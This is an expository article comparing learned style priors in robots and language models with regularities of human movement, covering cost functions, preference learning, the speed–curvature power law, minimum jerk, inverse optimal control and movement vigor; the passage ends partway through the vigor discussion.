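# Can a learned style of behavior carry over to new tasks? A comparison with regularities in human movement

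## What is a style prior, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A style prior is a learned preference for some ways of acting over others, which a system has before it meets a new task. Engineers give style priors to robots, animated characters and language models, usually by training these systems on people's judgements or recorded examples. A robot arm might learn to move hesitantly, and a language model might learn a patient, friendly character that it should keep whatever the question. Transfer means using in one task something learned in another, and only a test on the new task can show that it has happened. Scientists who study human movement have worked for decades on similar questions about people, such as whether someone who walks fast also reaches and writes fast.

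### Task and style

Suppose a person cautiously carries a full cup of coffee to a table and then cautiously opens a door. The task is what the person has to achieve, which is first to get the coffee to the table without spilling it and then to open the door. The style is how the person does it. Carrying the cup cautiously means taking short, slow steps and keeping the hand level, while opening the door cautiously may mean pulling slowly and pausing to see who is on the other side. The two movements have little in common besides slowness, so it is not obvious that a single learned quantity could underlie both.

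Roboticists distinguish task from style in much the same way. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, define a task as what the robot should do, such as pushing a door, and a style as how it should do it, such as slowly or forcefully. Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, describe a robot that opens the fridge door confidently and then reaches in cautiously to avoid knocking over the milk. Psychologists also consider motive. Niewiadomski, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding communicative action vitality forms in social contexts*, separate the goal of an action (what) from its intention (why) and its form (how), and point out that people can perform the same action gently or rudely.

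A workable criterion for style is that the task still gets done when the style changes. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow personal preferences, pairs the task "put the mug on the table" with requests to keep away from one area of the table or to turn the handle outward. A robot that ignores both requests can still put the mug on the table. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore score task completion and the following of preferences separately in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*. The line between task and style depends on how the task is worded, though. If the instruction is "put the mug on the table with the handle outward", the direction of the handle is part of the task. An experimenter therefore has to fix the task first and treat only what it leaves open as style.

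A style also has to last. Vidal and Lacquaniti (2021), in *Perceptual-motor styles*, reserve the word for a relatively stable and recognizable way of acting, as opposed to temporary variation. For example, carrying one cup slowly because the floor is wet does not show a style. Vidal and Lacquaniti allow that one person may have different styles in different contexts, so transfer has to be tested rather than assumed.

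Style is possible because of redundancy, which means that many movements, or many answers, achieve the same task equally well. According to Vidal and Lacquaniti, the human body has about 244 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), while placing a hand or a foot at a given position and angle takes only 6. Some 630 muscles act on those joints, about 2.6 for each degree of freedom, so infinitely many combinations of muscle force produce the same turning force at a joint.

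*Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) distinguishes these two levels. Muscle redundancy means that different muscle patterns can produce the same mechanical action, while task redundancy means that infinitely many mechanical actions can accomplish the same task. The paper's example is an object held still between the thumb and two fingers. If all three digits press harder in the right proportion, the object stays still, so the change is irrelevant to the task. If only the thumb presses harder, the object accelerates, so the change is relevant. How firmly the object is gripped is purely a matter of style, since the task does not depend on it. Language has its own kind of redundancy, since a correct answer to a medical question can be brief or long, blunt or gentle.

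Most styles affect task performance more than a firm grip does. Carrying the cup cautiously, for example, takes longer, and time usually matters. So a style prior has to do more than choose between equally good ways of doing a task, and there has to be some way of weighing it against the demands of the task.

### Style as a cost

The usual way is to write both as numbers to be minimized and add them up:

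total cost = task cost + λ × style cost

The task cost measures how badly a movement serves the task, for example in seconds taken or distance travelled. The style cost measures how far the movement departs from the desired style. The weight λ (lambda), the strength of the style, sets how much the style cost counts relative to the task cost. At λ = 0, style has no effect. At a very small λ, it affects only the choice between movements that serve the task almost equally well. As λ grows, the person or machine accepts worse task performance to stay closer to the style.

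Invented numbers for the cup and the door illustrate this. The task cost is measured in seconds, and the style cost is low for cautious movement.

| Movement | Task cost | Style cost | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1.2 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, brisk | 6 | 5 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 16 |
| Cup, careful | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 12 |
| Door, brisk | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Door, careful | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7 |

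At λ = 0.5 the brisk movement has the lower total in both tasks, and at λ = 2 the careful one does. At λ = 1.2 the same person, with the same style cost, carries the cup carefully but opens the door briskly. Carrying the cup carefully takes 4 seconds longer and lowers the style cost by 4, so it has the lower total once λ exceeds 1. Opening the door carefully takes 3 seconds longer and lowers the style cost by only 2, so λ must exceed 1.5. An observer who saw only the behavior might conclude that the caution had failed to transfer, even though the person's preference had not changed.

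Papers differ in how they write the sum. Zhou and Dragan put λ in front of the task term, so a larger λ makes the style weaker. They also impose part of the task as hard constraints, so the arm must get from start to goal without a collision, regardless of style. Work in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, often replaces costs with rewards and maximizes the sum. For example, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) adds a reward inferred from a preference for counterclockwise movement to the known reward for reaching a target.

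The task cost is usually easy to write down. The style cost is harder, because few people can give a formula for caution, though most can look at two movements and tell which is the more cautious. Pairwise preference learning uses such choices. It shows people pairs of examples, A and B, records which one they pick, and fits a cost C that makes their choices probable under the Bradley–Terry formula:

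P(A preferred to B) = exp(−C(A)) / (exp(−C(A)) + exp(−C(B)))

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Suppose the judges have to pick the more cautious of the two ways of opening the door. The careful opening has style cost 1 and the brisk one 3. Since exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.050, the formula gives 0.368 / 0.418 ≈ 0.88, so the judges should pick the careful opening about 88 times in 100. If a judge picks it, the error is small, −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If a judge picks the brisk opening, the error is −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13, and the fitting procedure moves the two costs closer together. Repeating these adjustments over many pairs yields the style cost.

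*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability depends only on the difference between the two costs, so costs of 101 and 103 would give the same 88 percent. If every style cost doubled, the difference would double too, and the probability would rise to about 98 percent. It would also rise if the judges agreed more often. Doubling the style cost and halving λ leaves the total cost unchanged, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the scale of the style cost is known. These comparisons can't determine λ either, because a judge who only answers "which looks more cautious?" gives no information about how many seconds caution is worth.

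C can be applied to movements that nobody has judged if it is a function of properties such as speed and height, but not if it is a separate score for each movement the judges saw. Fang and colleagues describe the same step for language models, where a shared reward function predicts preferences between answers to new prompts. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all examples lie on a single scale, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. For ten examples, it has to reproduce 45 pairwise probabilities with only 9 free numbers.

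A style cost of this kind acts as a statistical prior. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, derives a control rule in which the probability of a course of action is proportional to exp(−task cost / λ) times its prior probability, meaning its probability as default behavior. If the prior probability is proportional to exp(−style cost), the most probable course of action is the one that minimizes task cost + λ × style cost.

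The prior must not depend on which task comes next. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) withhold the task's identity from a prior that many tasks share, because a prior with full information could copy the best behavior for each task and would then contain nothing general.

### What might carry over

At least three things could explain why a style seems to persist from one task to the next. Suppose a cyclist slows down in bends.

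The cyclist may have a **surface habit**, a rule about the movement itself, such as always slowing down by half in a bend. The cyclist would then slow down even in wide bends that hardly need braking, but the habit would not affect how they ride on a straight road.

Or the cyclist may have an **objective**, such as to move smoothly. Slowing down then follows from the objective, and the cyclist works out how much to slow for each bend based on how tight it is. The same objective also implies braking gently before a traffic light, where there is no bend.

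A **personal setting** is a quantity that differs between people who may share the same objective, such as how much effort a person will make to arrive sooner. If it carries over, someone who cycles faster than others should also walk faster than others, even though cycling and walking speeds are very different. In the combined objective, λ or a weight inside either cost can be a personal setting.

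Behavior in one task seldom shows whether someone is pursuing an objective or following a habit. A cyclist who wants a smooth ride and one who halves their speed at every bend out of habit may ride identically on a road where all the bends are alike. Different objectives can also produce similar behavior. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* notes that models which minimize different costs can yield similar arm trajectories.

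Machine learning has a precise version of the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) contrasts behavior cloning, which copies what an expert does, with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward that the expert is maximizing. Copied behavior is tied to the conditions in which the machine learned it, while a recovered reward can in principle be used in new ones. But demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the reward. For example, an expert's behavior in an environment without stairs can't show how the expert values stairs. Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, which is a good reason to study style in more than one task from the start.

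### What counts as a test

The strictest test is **reuse unchanged**. The experimenter keeps everything learned in the old task, including λ, supplies only the new task's cost function, and fits nothing to behavior in the new task. Machine learning researchers call this zero-shot transfer, which *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes as performance in unseen contexts without any fine-tuning or adaptation period.

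The same test can be run on people. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, had volunteers push and pull a handle to steer a virtual mass toward a target. They fitted seven numbers to each person's behavior in a simple setting to describe how that person weighed effort against points. They then used the same numbers to predict what the person would do beside a virtual cliff, with and without random disturbances. The points for hitting the target stayed the same throughout. They reasoned that rewards differ between tasks but a person's sense of effort should not, because an arm is equally heavy whether it reaches for a bowl of cherries or a bowl of pits.

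A more lenient test is **reuse after adjusting only the strength**. The style cost stays the same, and the experimenter chooses a new λ for the new task. In the invented example, raising λ from 1.2 to 2 is enough to make the door-opening careful. Changing λ alters how much of the task one gives up for style, but not which of two movements the style cost rates as more cautious, so no positive λ can correct a cost that ranks door-openings in the wrong order.

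**Learning afresh** means fitting the style again with data from the new task. Success is not evidence of transfer, but it shows what level of performance is possible, which gives the other tests a benchmark. Learning afresh can still reveal transfer indirectly, if a learner who starts from the old style needs fewer examples than one who starts from nothing. *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning* describes how this might happen. Someone who has ridden many kinds of bicycle may have learned how their settings vary together, and can then search for a mountain bike's settings within that pattern instead of among all possible settings. Retraining a robot on demonstrations of the new task also counts as learning afresh, however much the robot keeps from before, because it changes far more than one number.

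These tests are all easier to pass when the new task is close to the old one. Zhou and Dragan distinguish task instances from task types. A **new instance** of a known task has the same criterion of success but different details, such as another cup, a longer walk or a different starting position. A **new kind** of task has a different criterion of success, as when the person puts down the cup and opens the door. Hong and colleagues test transfer to both. In simulation, they test new combinations of object and receptacle in pick-and-place tasks, and on a real arm they test transfer from pick-and-place to pushing and from air hockey to billiards. For language models, the corresponding terms are in-domain, for subject matter that was present in training, and out-of-domain, for subject matter that was absent from it.

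The distinction affects whether we can calculate the style cost for a new task. If caution with the cup was learned as "keep the liquid level", we can calculate the cost for any other cup but not for a door. If it was learned as "keep the hand slow", we can calculate it for both, but we would still need to find out whether people watching a slow hand on a door handle would call it cautious.

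## Which regularities of human movement hold across tasks, and why?

People slow down in tight bends, whether they are drawing, walking or following a moving dot with their eyes. Researchers have measured this slowing for decades, and they can calculate in advance how much slowing would keep movement along a given path smooth. Comparing the two offers a way to tell whether people slow down out of habit or because they aim to move smoothly.

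### The speed–curvature power law

Binet and Courtier reported in 1893 that people take longer to draw a tight arc than a shallow arc of the same length, as Fraser, Di Luca and Cook recount in *Biological kinematics* (2025). Ninety years later Lacquaniti, Terzuolo and Viviani turned the observation into a formula, using recordings of people who traced ellipses over and over:

v = k × κ^(−β), with β close to 1/3

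Here v is the speed of the hand and κ (kappa) is the curvature of the path, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. The gain k sets the overall pace, and the exponent β (beta) sets how strongly speed depends on curvature. Suppose a hand moves at 40 centimeters per second along a stretch that fits a circle of radius 8 centimeters. Where the path tightens to a radius of 1 centimeter, the curvature is eight times as high. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the hand should slow by half, to 20 centimeters per second. Many papers call this the two-thirds power law because they describe angular speed, the rate at which the direction of travel changes. Angular speed equals v × κ, so it is proportional to curvature to the power 2/3.

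Researchers later found the relation beyond human drawing, mostly in movements that have little in common with it. Fraser and colleagues list smooth pursuit (the eye movement that follows a moving target), tongue movements in speech, foot and whole-body movements in walking, drawing by monkeys, and crawling by fruit fly larvae and bumblebees.

The tongue is a particularly useful case because it has no skeleton. It changes shape when its muscles contract against one another, so explanations based on arm joints cannot apply to it. Kuberski and Gafos (2019), in *The speed-curvature power law in tongue movements of repetitive speech*, recorded about 25,000 tongue movements from nine speakers repeating "ta" or "ka" to a metronome at eight rates, from 30 to 570 beats per minute. Speed fell as curvature increased, following a power law whose exponent and gain both changed with speaking rate.

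### Where the exponent changes

Slowing in bends is very widespread, but the exponent is less stable. Both the size and the pace of the movement affect it. Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, report that Schaal and Sternad found deviations of 30 to 40 percent in large ellipses. According to Fraser and colleagues, Wann and colleagues obtained a consistent one third when people drew about 1.5 ellipses per second, but not always at a comfortable rate of one per second.

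The exponent can also differ between tight and shallow curves along a single path. The simple formula must fail where a path is straight, because curvature there is zero and the hand would need infinite speed. Tyler et al. (2025), in *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory guided trajectories*, studied people who drew complex shapes from memory without seeing what they drew. In tight curves, their speed depended on curvature more steeply than the one-third law predicts. In shallow curves, their speed levelled off.

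Walking follows the law with somewhat different exponents from drawing. In *Movement Timing and Invariance Arise from Several Geometries*, Bennequin, Fuchs and colleagues (2009) propose that the time a movement takes depends on a mixture of several measures of distance along the path. If only ordinary distance mattered, a person would move at constant speed. Equi-affine distance counts a tightly curved centimeter as longer than a straight one, and covering equi-affine distance at a constant rate gives exactly the one-third law. This measure contributed most in both drawing and walking. In walking, ordinary distance contributed second most, which by itself makes speed depend less on curvature. In drawing, the second-largest contribution came from a third measure, which stays the same when the figure is resized or stretched.

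The exponent is further from one third in other species. Fraser and colleagues point out that it is near one quarter for crawling fruit fly larvae and near two thirds for the tips of elephants' trunks, although researchers have cited both animals as evidence of a universal law. When curvature rises eightfold, an animal with an exponent of one quarter keeps 59 percent of its speed, and one with an exponent of two thirds keeps 25 percent.

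### How one objective produces many exponents

Huh and Sejnowski (2015), in *Spectrum of power laws for curved hand movements*, showed that a single objective, minimum jerk, can produce a range of exponents. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel when a driver brakes abruptly. The hypothesis is that people keep the total squared jerk of a movement as small as they can. This version of the model fixes the path and total duration in advance, so only the hand's speed at each point can vary.

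A slowly tightening spiral is the easiest case. A hand that goes round a circle of curvature κ at a steady speed v has a jerk of size κ²v³. On the spiral, the smoothest movement keeps this quantity constant, so v must be proportional to κ^(−2/3). On an ellipse, the curvature rises and falls twice in every turn. A hand that used the spiral's exponent would have to brake and accelerate hard each time, which adds jerk. The speed of the smoothest movement therefore varies less on an ellipse, and less still on a path with more corners per turn.

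The feature of the path that matters is its angular frequency φ (phi), the number of times that curvature rises and falls while the direction of travel turns through a full circle. An ellipse has φ = 2 and a rounded square has φ = 4. For a path whose curvature, on a logarithmic scale, follows a sine wave as the direction turns, Huh and Sejnowski derived an approximate exponent:

β(φ) = (2/3) × (1 + φ²/2) / (1 + φ² + φ⁴/15)

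The exponent is (2/3) × 3 / 6.07 ≈ 0.330 for the ellipse, close to the familiar one third, and (2/3) × 9 / 34.07 ≈ 0.176 for the rounded square. It approaches 2/3 as φ approaches zero and falls toward 0 as φ grows.

Suppose an engineer measures people drawing ellipses and programs a robot to draw rounded squares with the same exponent. The curvature at the square's corners is eight times the curvature along its sides. A person who minimizes jerk slows at the corners to 8^(−0.176) ≈ 0.69 of the speed along the sides, while the robot slows to 8^(−0.330) ≈ 0.50. The robot therefore takes its corners about 27 percent too slowly (0.50 / 0.69 ≈ 0.73). If the engineer had programmed the robot to minimize jerk instead of copying the exponent, it could have calculated the right speed for the square without any new measurements.

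To test the formula, Huh and Sejnowski had people trace such shapes on a tablet with a fingertip. When eight people drew spirals, the exponent averaged 0.697, close to the predicted 0.667 and far from one third. Across the other shapes, the exponent fell as φ rose, as predicted, even though the formula has no adjustable numbers to fit to the data.

In a later study, *The relationship between speed and curvature differs in autistic and non-autistic tracing* (Cook, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), autistic and non-autistic adults traced seven shapes. Exponents again fell as φ rose, and they were slightly higher on average among autistic participants. In both groups, they differed significantly from the values that the paper lists as theoretical. Those values are actually exponents that Huh and Sejnowski measured in one participant, but the formula's predictions also differ from the new measurements,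 as the table shows. The table's last column gives the averages for non-autistic participants, calculated by adding the published coefficients.

| Path | φ | Predicted exponent | Speed left after an eightfold rise in curvature | One participant, Huh and Sejnowski | Group average, Cook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 2/33 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Double-nested loops | 2/5 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
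| Ellipse | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Rounded triangle | 3 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Rounded square | 4 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The formula works well for ellipses and triangles in both studies, but in the newer one it is well off for spirals and nested loops. A fixed exponent of one third would be further off than the formula for the spiral and about as far off for the square.

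The curvature of most real paths mixes several frequencies. If someone draws an ellipse that slowly grows, the speed follows an exponent near one third within each loop and near two thirds from one loop to the next. Huh and Sejnowski split the curvature into its frequencies, apply the right exponent to each and add the results. This method predicted the speed of free doodles better than the one-third law did. It also implies that the best speed at any point depends on the shape of the path for about one radian (57 degrees) of turning before and after that point. Under a fixed one-third law, a person would need to know only the curvature at the current point.

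Some exceptions remain unexplained. Minimum jerk predicts the same exponent whatever the ellipse's size or the speed of the movement, so it can't explain why the exponent varies with both. According to Fischer and colleagues, Schaal and Sternad think that people change their joint angles smoothly and that the law is a by-product. Hand position doesn't depend linearly on joint angles, which could make the exponent vary with size.

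The elephant results may be easier to explain. Fraser and colleagues suggest that a trunk tip might trace pieces of spirals, for which the predicted exponent is 2/3. By the same reasoning, an exponent of 1/4 would fit larvae whose paths had just under three oscillations per turn. But the right mixture of shapes can produce any exponent between 0 and 2/3, so these explanations are weak until someone measures the shapes of the paths.

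Bennequin and colleagues propose a rival account, a mixture of distance measures, which fitted their drawing and walking data better than minimum jerk in most cases, even after a penalty for its extra adjustable parameters. However, those parameters have to be estimated from the movements, while the minimum-jerk formula needs only the shape of the path. This gives minimum jerk a considerable advantage for transfer to a shape that nobody has drawn yet.

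### Can the analysis manufacture the law?

All of this assumes that the measured exponents are real. One reason to doubt them is that researchers calculate speed and curvature from the same recording, and the formula for curvature includes speed. The formula is κ = q / v³, where v is speed and q is a quantity computed from velocity and acceleration. Rearranging gives v = q^(1/3) × κ^(−1/3), which has the same form as the one-third law. If q varied with no relation to curvature, a straight line fitted to log speed against log curvature would have a slope of −1/3 whatever the person was doing. Marken and Shaffer have argued on such grounds that the law is a statistical illusion.

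The algebra does not force this result, though. If someone drew an ellipse at constant speed, q would rise in proportion to curvature and the true exponent would be 0. Researchers can therefore check the analysis by running it on a constant-speed ellipse and seeing whether it returns 0.

The usual analysis often fails the check. Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues showed in *Noise and the Two-Thirds Power Law* that white noise, in which each position is random and independent of the last, follows the law. They also simulated ellipses 100 millimeters long, traced at constant speed, and added random position errors of about 2 millimeters, roughly what people make when drawing, as Fraser and colleagues describe. The analysis returned an exponent of about one third.

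Filtering can distort the results even when the recordings contain no noise. Researchers usually remove rapid fluctuations with a Butterworth filter. They run it forward and then backward to avoid shifting events in time, but the second pass doubles the filter's order, making it stronger than its stated order suggests. Schaal and Sternad found that a filter of this strength turns a constant-speed ellipse into one with an exponent of one third. Fitting a straight line to logarithms also causes problems, because the standard method treats curvature as free of error and taking logarithms gives too little weight to errors at high speeds.

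Fraser and colleagues reproduced these failures and tested a remedy. They replaced the Butterworth filter with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which smooths the data and computes velocity and acceleration in one step, and they fitted the power law directly to the untransformed values. For constant-speed ellipses, the new procedure gave an exponent that was not exactly 0 but was no longer one third. For real ellipses drawn by 14 people, the old and new methods agreed on one third to within 10 percent. The law therefore still holds for ellipses, but a value of one third obtained from noisy data with the old procedure is weak evidence for it.

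They have not yet applied the remedy to the other shapes. But a bias toward one third would make the exponents for spirals and squares look more alike than they are, so it would not by itself create the wide spread between them.

Physical smoothing can also produce the law without any artifact in the analysis. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, a robot arm followed a point that moved round an ellipse at constant speed. The arm kept up at low speeds, but at the highest speed it traced a smaller ellipse and slowed down in the bends, with an exponent of about one third. Muscles and joints also smooth movement, so an exponent of one third on an ellipse is weak evidence of what a person is trying to achieve. The pattern of exponents across many shapes is better evidence. Huh and Sejnowski argue that a filter acting in time is unlikely to give each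 shape its own exponent.

### Jerk, noise and feedback

Minimum jerk originated as a model of reaching, which Flash and Hogan published in 1985. For a straight reach of length L and duration T that starts and ends at rest, the smoothest movement is

x(t) = L × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T

The model predicts that speed rises and falls in a symmetrical bell shape, with a peak of 1.875 times the average. A 30-centimeter reach that takes 0.6 seconds should peak at about 94 centimeters per second, halfway through. Real reaches come close to this prediction. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, the peak was between 1.8 and 2.1 times the average, but people spent only 42 percent of the time speeding up, rather than the predicted half.

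Minimum jerk describes smooth movement but doesn't explain why people move smoothly. According to *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, saving effort doesn't explain it either if effort is measured as mechanical work or squared muscle force, because minimizing these predicts movements that are not smooth or whose speed is not bell-shaped.

Harris and Wolpert offered a different reason in 1998, based on noise in the signals that drive the muscles. As Fischer and colleagues explain, this noise grows with the size of the signal, so a strong, abrupt command moves the arm quickly but makes its final position more variable. Harris and Wolpert suggested that, for a given duration, people choose the movement whose endpoint varies least. These movements are smooth because abrupt changes of speed need large commands, which add noise. Their account gives a better reason to expect transfer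 than jerk does, since the same argument applies to any noisy effector. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes the approach as a unifying account of eye and arm movements.

It also helps to explain a second regularity, Fitts's law, which predicts how long it takes to reach a target of width W at distance D:

movement time = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

A target 2 centimeters wide at a distance of 30 centimeters gives log₂(16) = 4. Widening it to 10 centimeters gives log₂(4) = 2, so the part of the time that depends on difficulty halves. Faster movements need larger motor commands, which scatter the endpoints more, so people have to slow down to hit a small target. The logarithmic form is general, but the constants a and b depend on the amount of noise and the limb's mechanics, so, as with the speed–curvature law, values fitted to one limb are likely to be wrong for another.

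Fischer and colleagues tested how much follows from these assumptions alone. They simulated an arm with seven joint movements and noisy control, and trained a controller by trial and error to reach randomly placed targets as quickly as possible. Its reward was the negative of the time taken, with no term for smoothness or slowing down. The trained controller made 6,500 test reaches, all successful, and its median times followed Fitts's law almost perfectly. It then traced an ellipse through a series of target points, which it had not been trained to do, and slowed in the bends with an exponent of about 0.35. The power law accounted for 71 percent of the variation in speed. One objective thus produced both regularities, which also shows that minimum jerk is not the only objective that fits ellipses.

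In the minimum-jerk and minimum-variance models, a person plans the whole movement and then carries it out. Todorov and Jordan's 2002 theory of optimal feedback control does not separate these steps. At each moment, the controller estimates the body's current state from the senses and chooses the command that minimizes the expected combined error and effort over the rest of the movement. If something pushes the hand aside, the controller finds the best way to finish from the hand's new position rather than returning it to a planned path.

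The theory implies that people should correct only the deviations that harm the task, a principle called minimal intervention. Suppose someone has to touch a vertical bar at any height, with a penalty equal to the squared horizontal distance from the bar plus a small amount for effort. If a push moves the hand 3 centimeters sideways, it will miss the bar, so a correction is worth the effort. The hand would still touch the bar after a 3-centimeter push upward, so correcting that push would use effort and add noise without any gain.

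In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, people reached to such a bar. As expected, their endpoints varied three times as much up and down the bar as in depth, where an error meant missing it. But most people kept to a preferred region of the bar for each starting posture, which suggests that something other than success guided them. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas also found that people actively control task-irrelevant variables.

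### Do people minimize the same cost in every task?

Jerk, endpoint variance, effort and time have each described some movements well. To test whether a single cost, or a single mixture of costs, fits several tasks, researchers can use inverse optimal control, which infers the cost from the movement. They list candidate costs and guess a weight for each. A computer then finds the movement that minimizes the weighted sum and compares it with what people did. The researchers adjust the weights and repeat the process until the match stops improving.

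Berret and colleagues applied this method to the reaches toward a bar. Twenty people closed their eyes and touched the bar from five starting postures, making 2,000 movements in all. The researchers used a bar instead of a point because the predictions of different costs differ more when people can choose where to touch. Of the eight candidate costs, mechanical energy made up about 40 percent of the total on average, and smoothness of the joint angles about 35 percent. Fifteen of the twenty people fitted this pattern. A combination of costs with the same weights for every person and posture matched the paths better than any single cost.

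The minimum-jerk model of the hand, which fits drawing well, fit these movements poorly. It predicts that the finger takes the shortest straight line to the bar, but the finger usually followed a curve, and it moved upward from three of the postures and downward from the other two.

These results may be compatible. When someone traces an ellipse, the task fixes the path, and hand smoothness only has to determine the speed along it. When someone reaches for a bar, the task leaves both the path and the speed open. Berret and colleagues suggest a similar division for drawing a straight line, where hand smoothness would determine the line, while energy and joint smoothness would determine the angles of the arm. They also expect the weights on these criteria to change with the goal. Someone jumping as high as possible would care less about energy but would still need smooth joint movements to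 avoid injury.

Other studies also suggest that the weights shift. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, energy alone predicted reaches badly, with an average error of 15.5 centimeters. A cost based only on the geometry and timing of the movement had an error of 6.2 centimeters, and a mixture of costs had 5.5, which was not a significant improvement. Energy was one of the better single costs for the bar but the worst here, even though both tasks involved reaching. The weights can even change within one movement. *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives* found that people jumping to a target prioritized their center of mass at takeoff and landing, and their distance from the target in flight.

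*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a single universal cost function may be unrealistic. *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses* holds that accuracy, variability, effort and time describe many arm movements well, but that the balance between them probably depends on the movement and the person.

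In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for a shared cost function. They reanalyzed data from 15 people in the bar experiment and let the weights change during the reach. They fitted one cost function for each person in each posture, one for each person across all postures, and one for everyone. Joint acceleration dominated in every fit, especially near the start and end of the movement, while energy mattered little.

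The paper reports that the cost function shared by everyone reduced prediction error by about 27 percent compared with the original fixed weights, but that figure seems to rest on a row copied from the wrong table. Averaging the paper's results for the five postures gives an error of 12.5 degrees with the shared function and 15.7 degrees with the fixed weights, a reduction of 20 percent. The more informative result is that error rose when a cost function had to cover several postures, but rose no further when it also had to cover several people. The error was 9.7 degrees with a separate function for each person and posture, and 12.5 degrees with either one function per person or one for everyone.

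One reason for caution about what such fits reveal is that different cost functions can fit equally well. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* compared two feedback controllers for handling a complex object, one minimizing effort and the other minimizing jerk. They produced different movements until the model included the arm's mechanical resistance to being moved, after which they matched human behavior equally well. The two analyses of the bar data may rank joint acceleration and energy in opposite orders for similar reasons, since they used different methods and measured the match differently.

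The other is that a theory can explain almost anything if its weights may change with every task. Berret and colleagues acknowledge that such a theory could be impossible to refute. It becomes testable only if researchers fix the weights in one task and predict behavior in another, as Berniker and colleagues did with their virtual cliff. The time-varying cost of Mehrdad and colleagues is hard to use in this way because it assigns weights to successive moments of one particular reach, and drawing and walking have no corresponding moments. A fixed mixture is easier to carry over. Berret and colleagues applied the same 10 to 1 weighting between energy and joint acceleration to ordinary reaches toward a point, and it predicted those paths accurately too. However, reaching for a point is similar to reaching for a bar, and they did not try the same weights on drawing or walking.

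## Do people keep a personal style of movement from task to task?

People differ visibly in how they move, above all in pace, even though a shared cost function predicted people's reaches toward a bar about as well as a separate function for each person did. If pace is a personal trait, people who walk fast should also reach for a cup fast, and perhaps even move their eyes fast.

### Vigor

Vigor is a person's speed divided by the average speed of other people making the same movement. Suppose the average person walks at 1.3 meters per second and reaches with a peak speed of 0.5 meters per second. Someone who walks at 1.56 and reaches at 0.6 has a vigor of 1.2 in both. Someone with a vigor of 1.2 in walking and 0.8 in reaching may have a consistent pace within each task, but it doesn't carry over from one to the other.

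Reppert, Rigas and colleagues (2018), in *Movement Vigor as a Traitlike Attribute of Individuality*, measured reaches, head turns, and saccades, the eyes' quick jumps from one point to another. Arm and head vigor were strongly correlated, so people who turned their heads faster than others also reached faster. Eye vigor was not strongly correlated with either. Vigorous people also reacted sooner when a target appeared.

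These people were just as accurate as slower people, whether they moved the eyes, the head or the arm. Under Fitts's law, a person who hurries has to accept a larger target, but the law describes what happens when one person speeds up, so it doesn't imply that fast people miss more often than slow ones. Reppert and colleagues conclude that vigorous people are more willing to exert effort but no more willing to miss.

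The link between head and arm may arise because people often turn the head and reach at the same time, rather than from a more general trait. Hadjidimitrakis (2020) discusses a study in which hand speed during a reach was much more strongly correlated with head speed than with gaze speed. Comparing arms with legs is a harder test of a shared trait. Labaune, Deroche and colleagues (2020), in *Vigor of reaching, walking, and gazing movements*, tested 20 people and found that those who reached faster also tended to walk faster. The correlation between the two arms was high, but the evidence for a shared trait was weaker for walking. Saccades were uncorrelated with both reaching and walking. With a sample of 20, estimates of a correlation's strength are rough. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from under 0.1 to almost 0.8.

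The eyes may be an exception because of how researchers test them. In most experiments, a target appears and the eyes jump to it by reflex, whereas people start walking when they choose. Labaune, Deroche and Berret (2025), in *La vigueur des saccades oculaires de différentes natures*, compared these reflexive saccades with voluntary ones, in which 30 people chose one of seven visible targets and looked at it. Vigor in the two kinds of saccade correlated at 0.41, so each accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the other. They infer that voluntary saccades would also be unrelated to limb movements, but they did not measure limb movements, and with a correlation this modest, voluntary saccades could still behave differently.

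### A personal cost of time

Why would someone's arms and legs share a pace? Shadmehr and Ahmed (2021), in *Précis of Vigor*, argue that the brain chooses speeds in the same way as it chooses what to do, by trying to maximize what ecologists call the capture rate:

capture rate = (rewards gained − effort spent) / time taken

Moving faster brings the reward sooner but takes more energy. A person who values time highly, or doesn't much mind effort, should therefore move faster with any part of the body.

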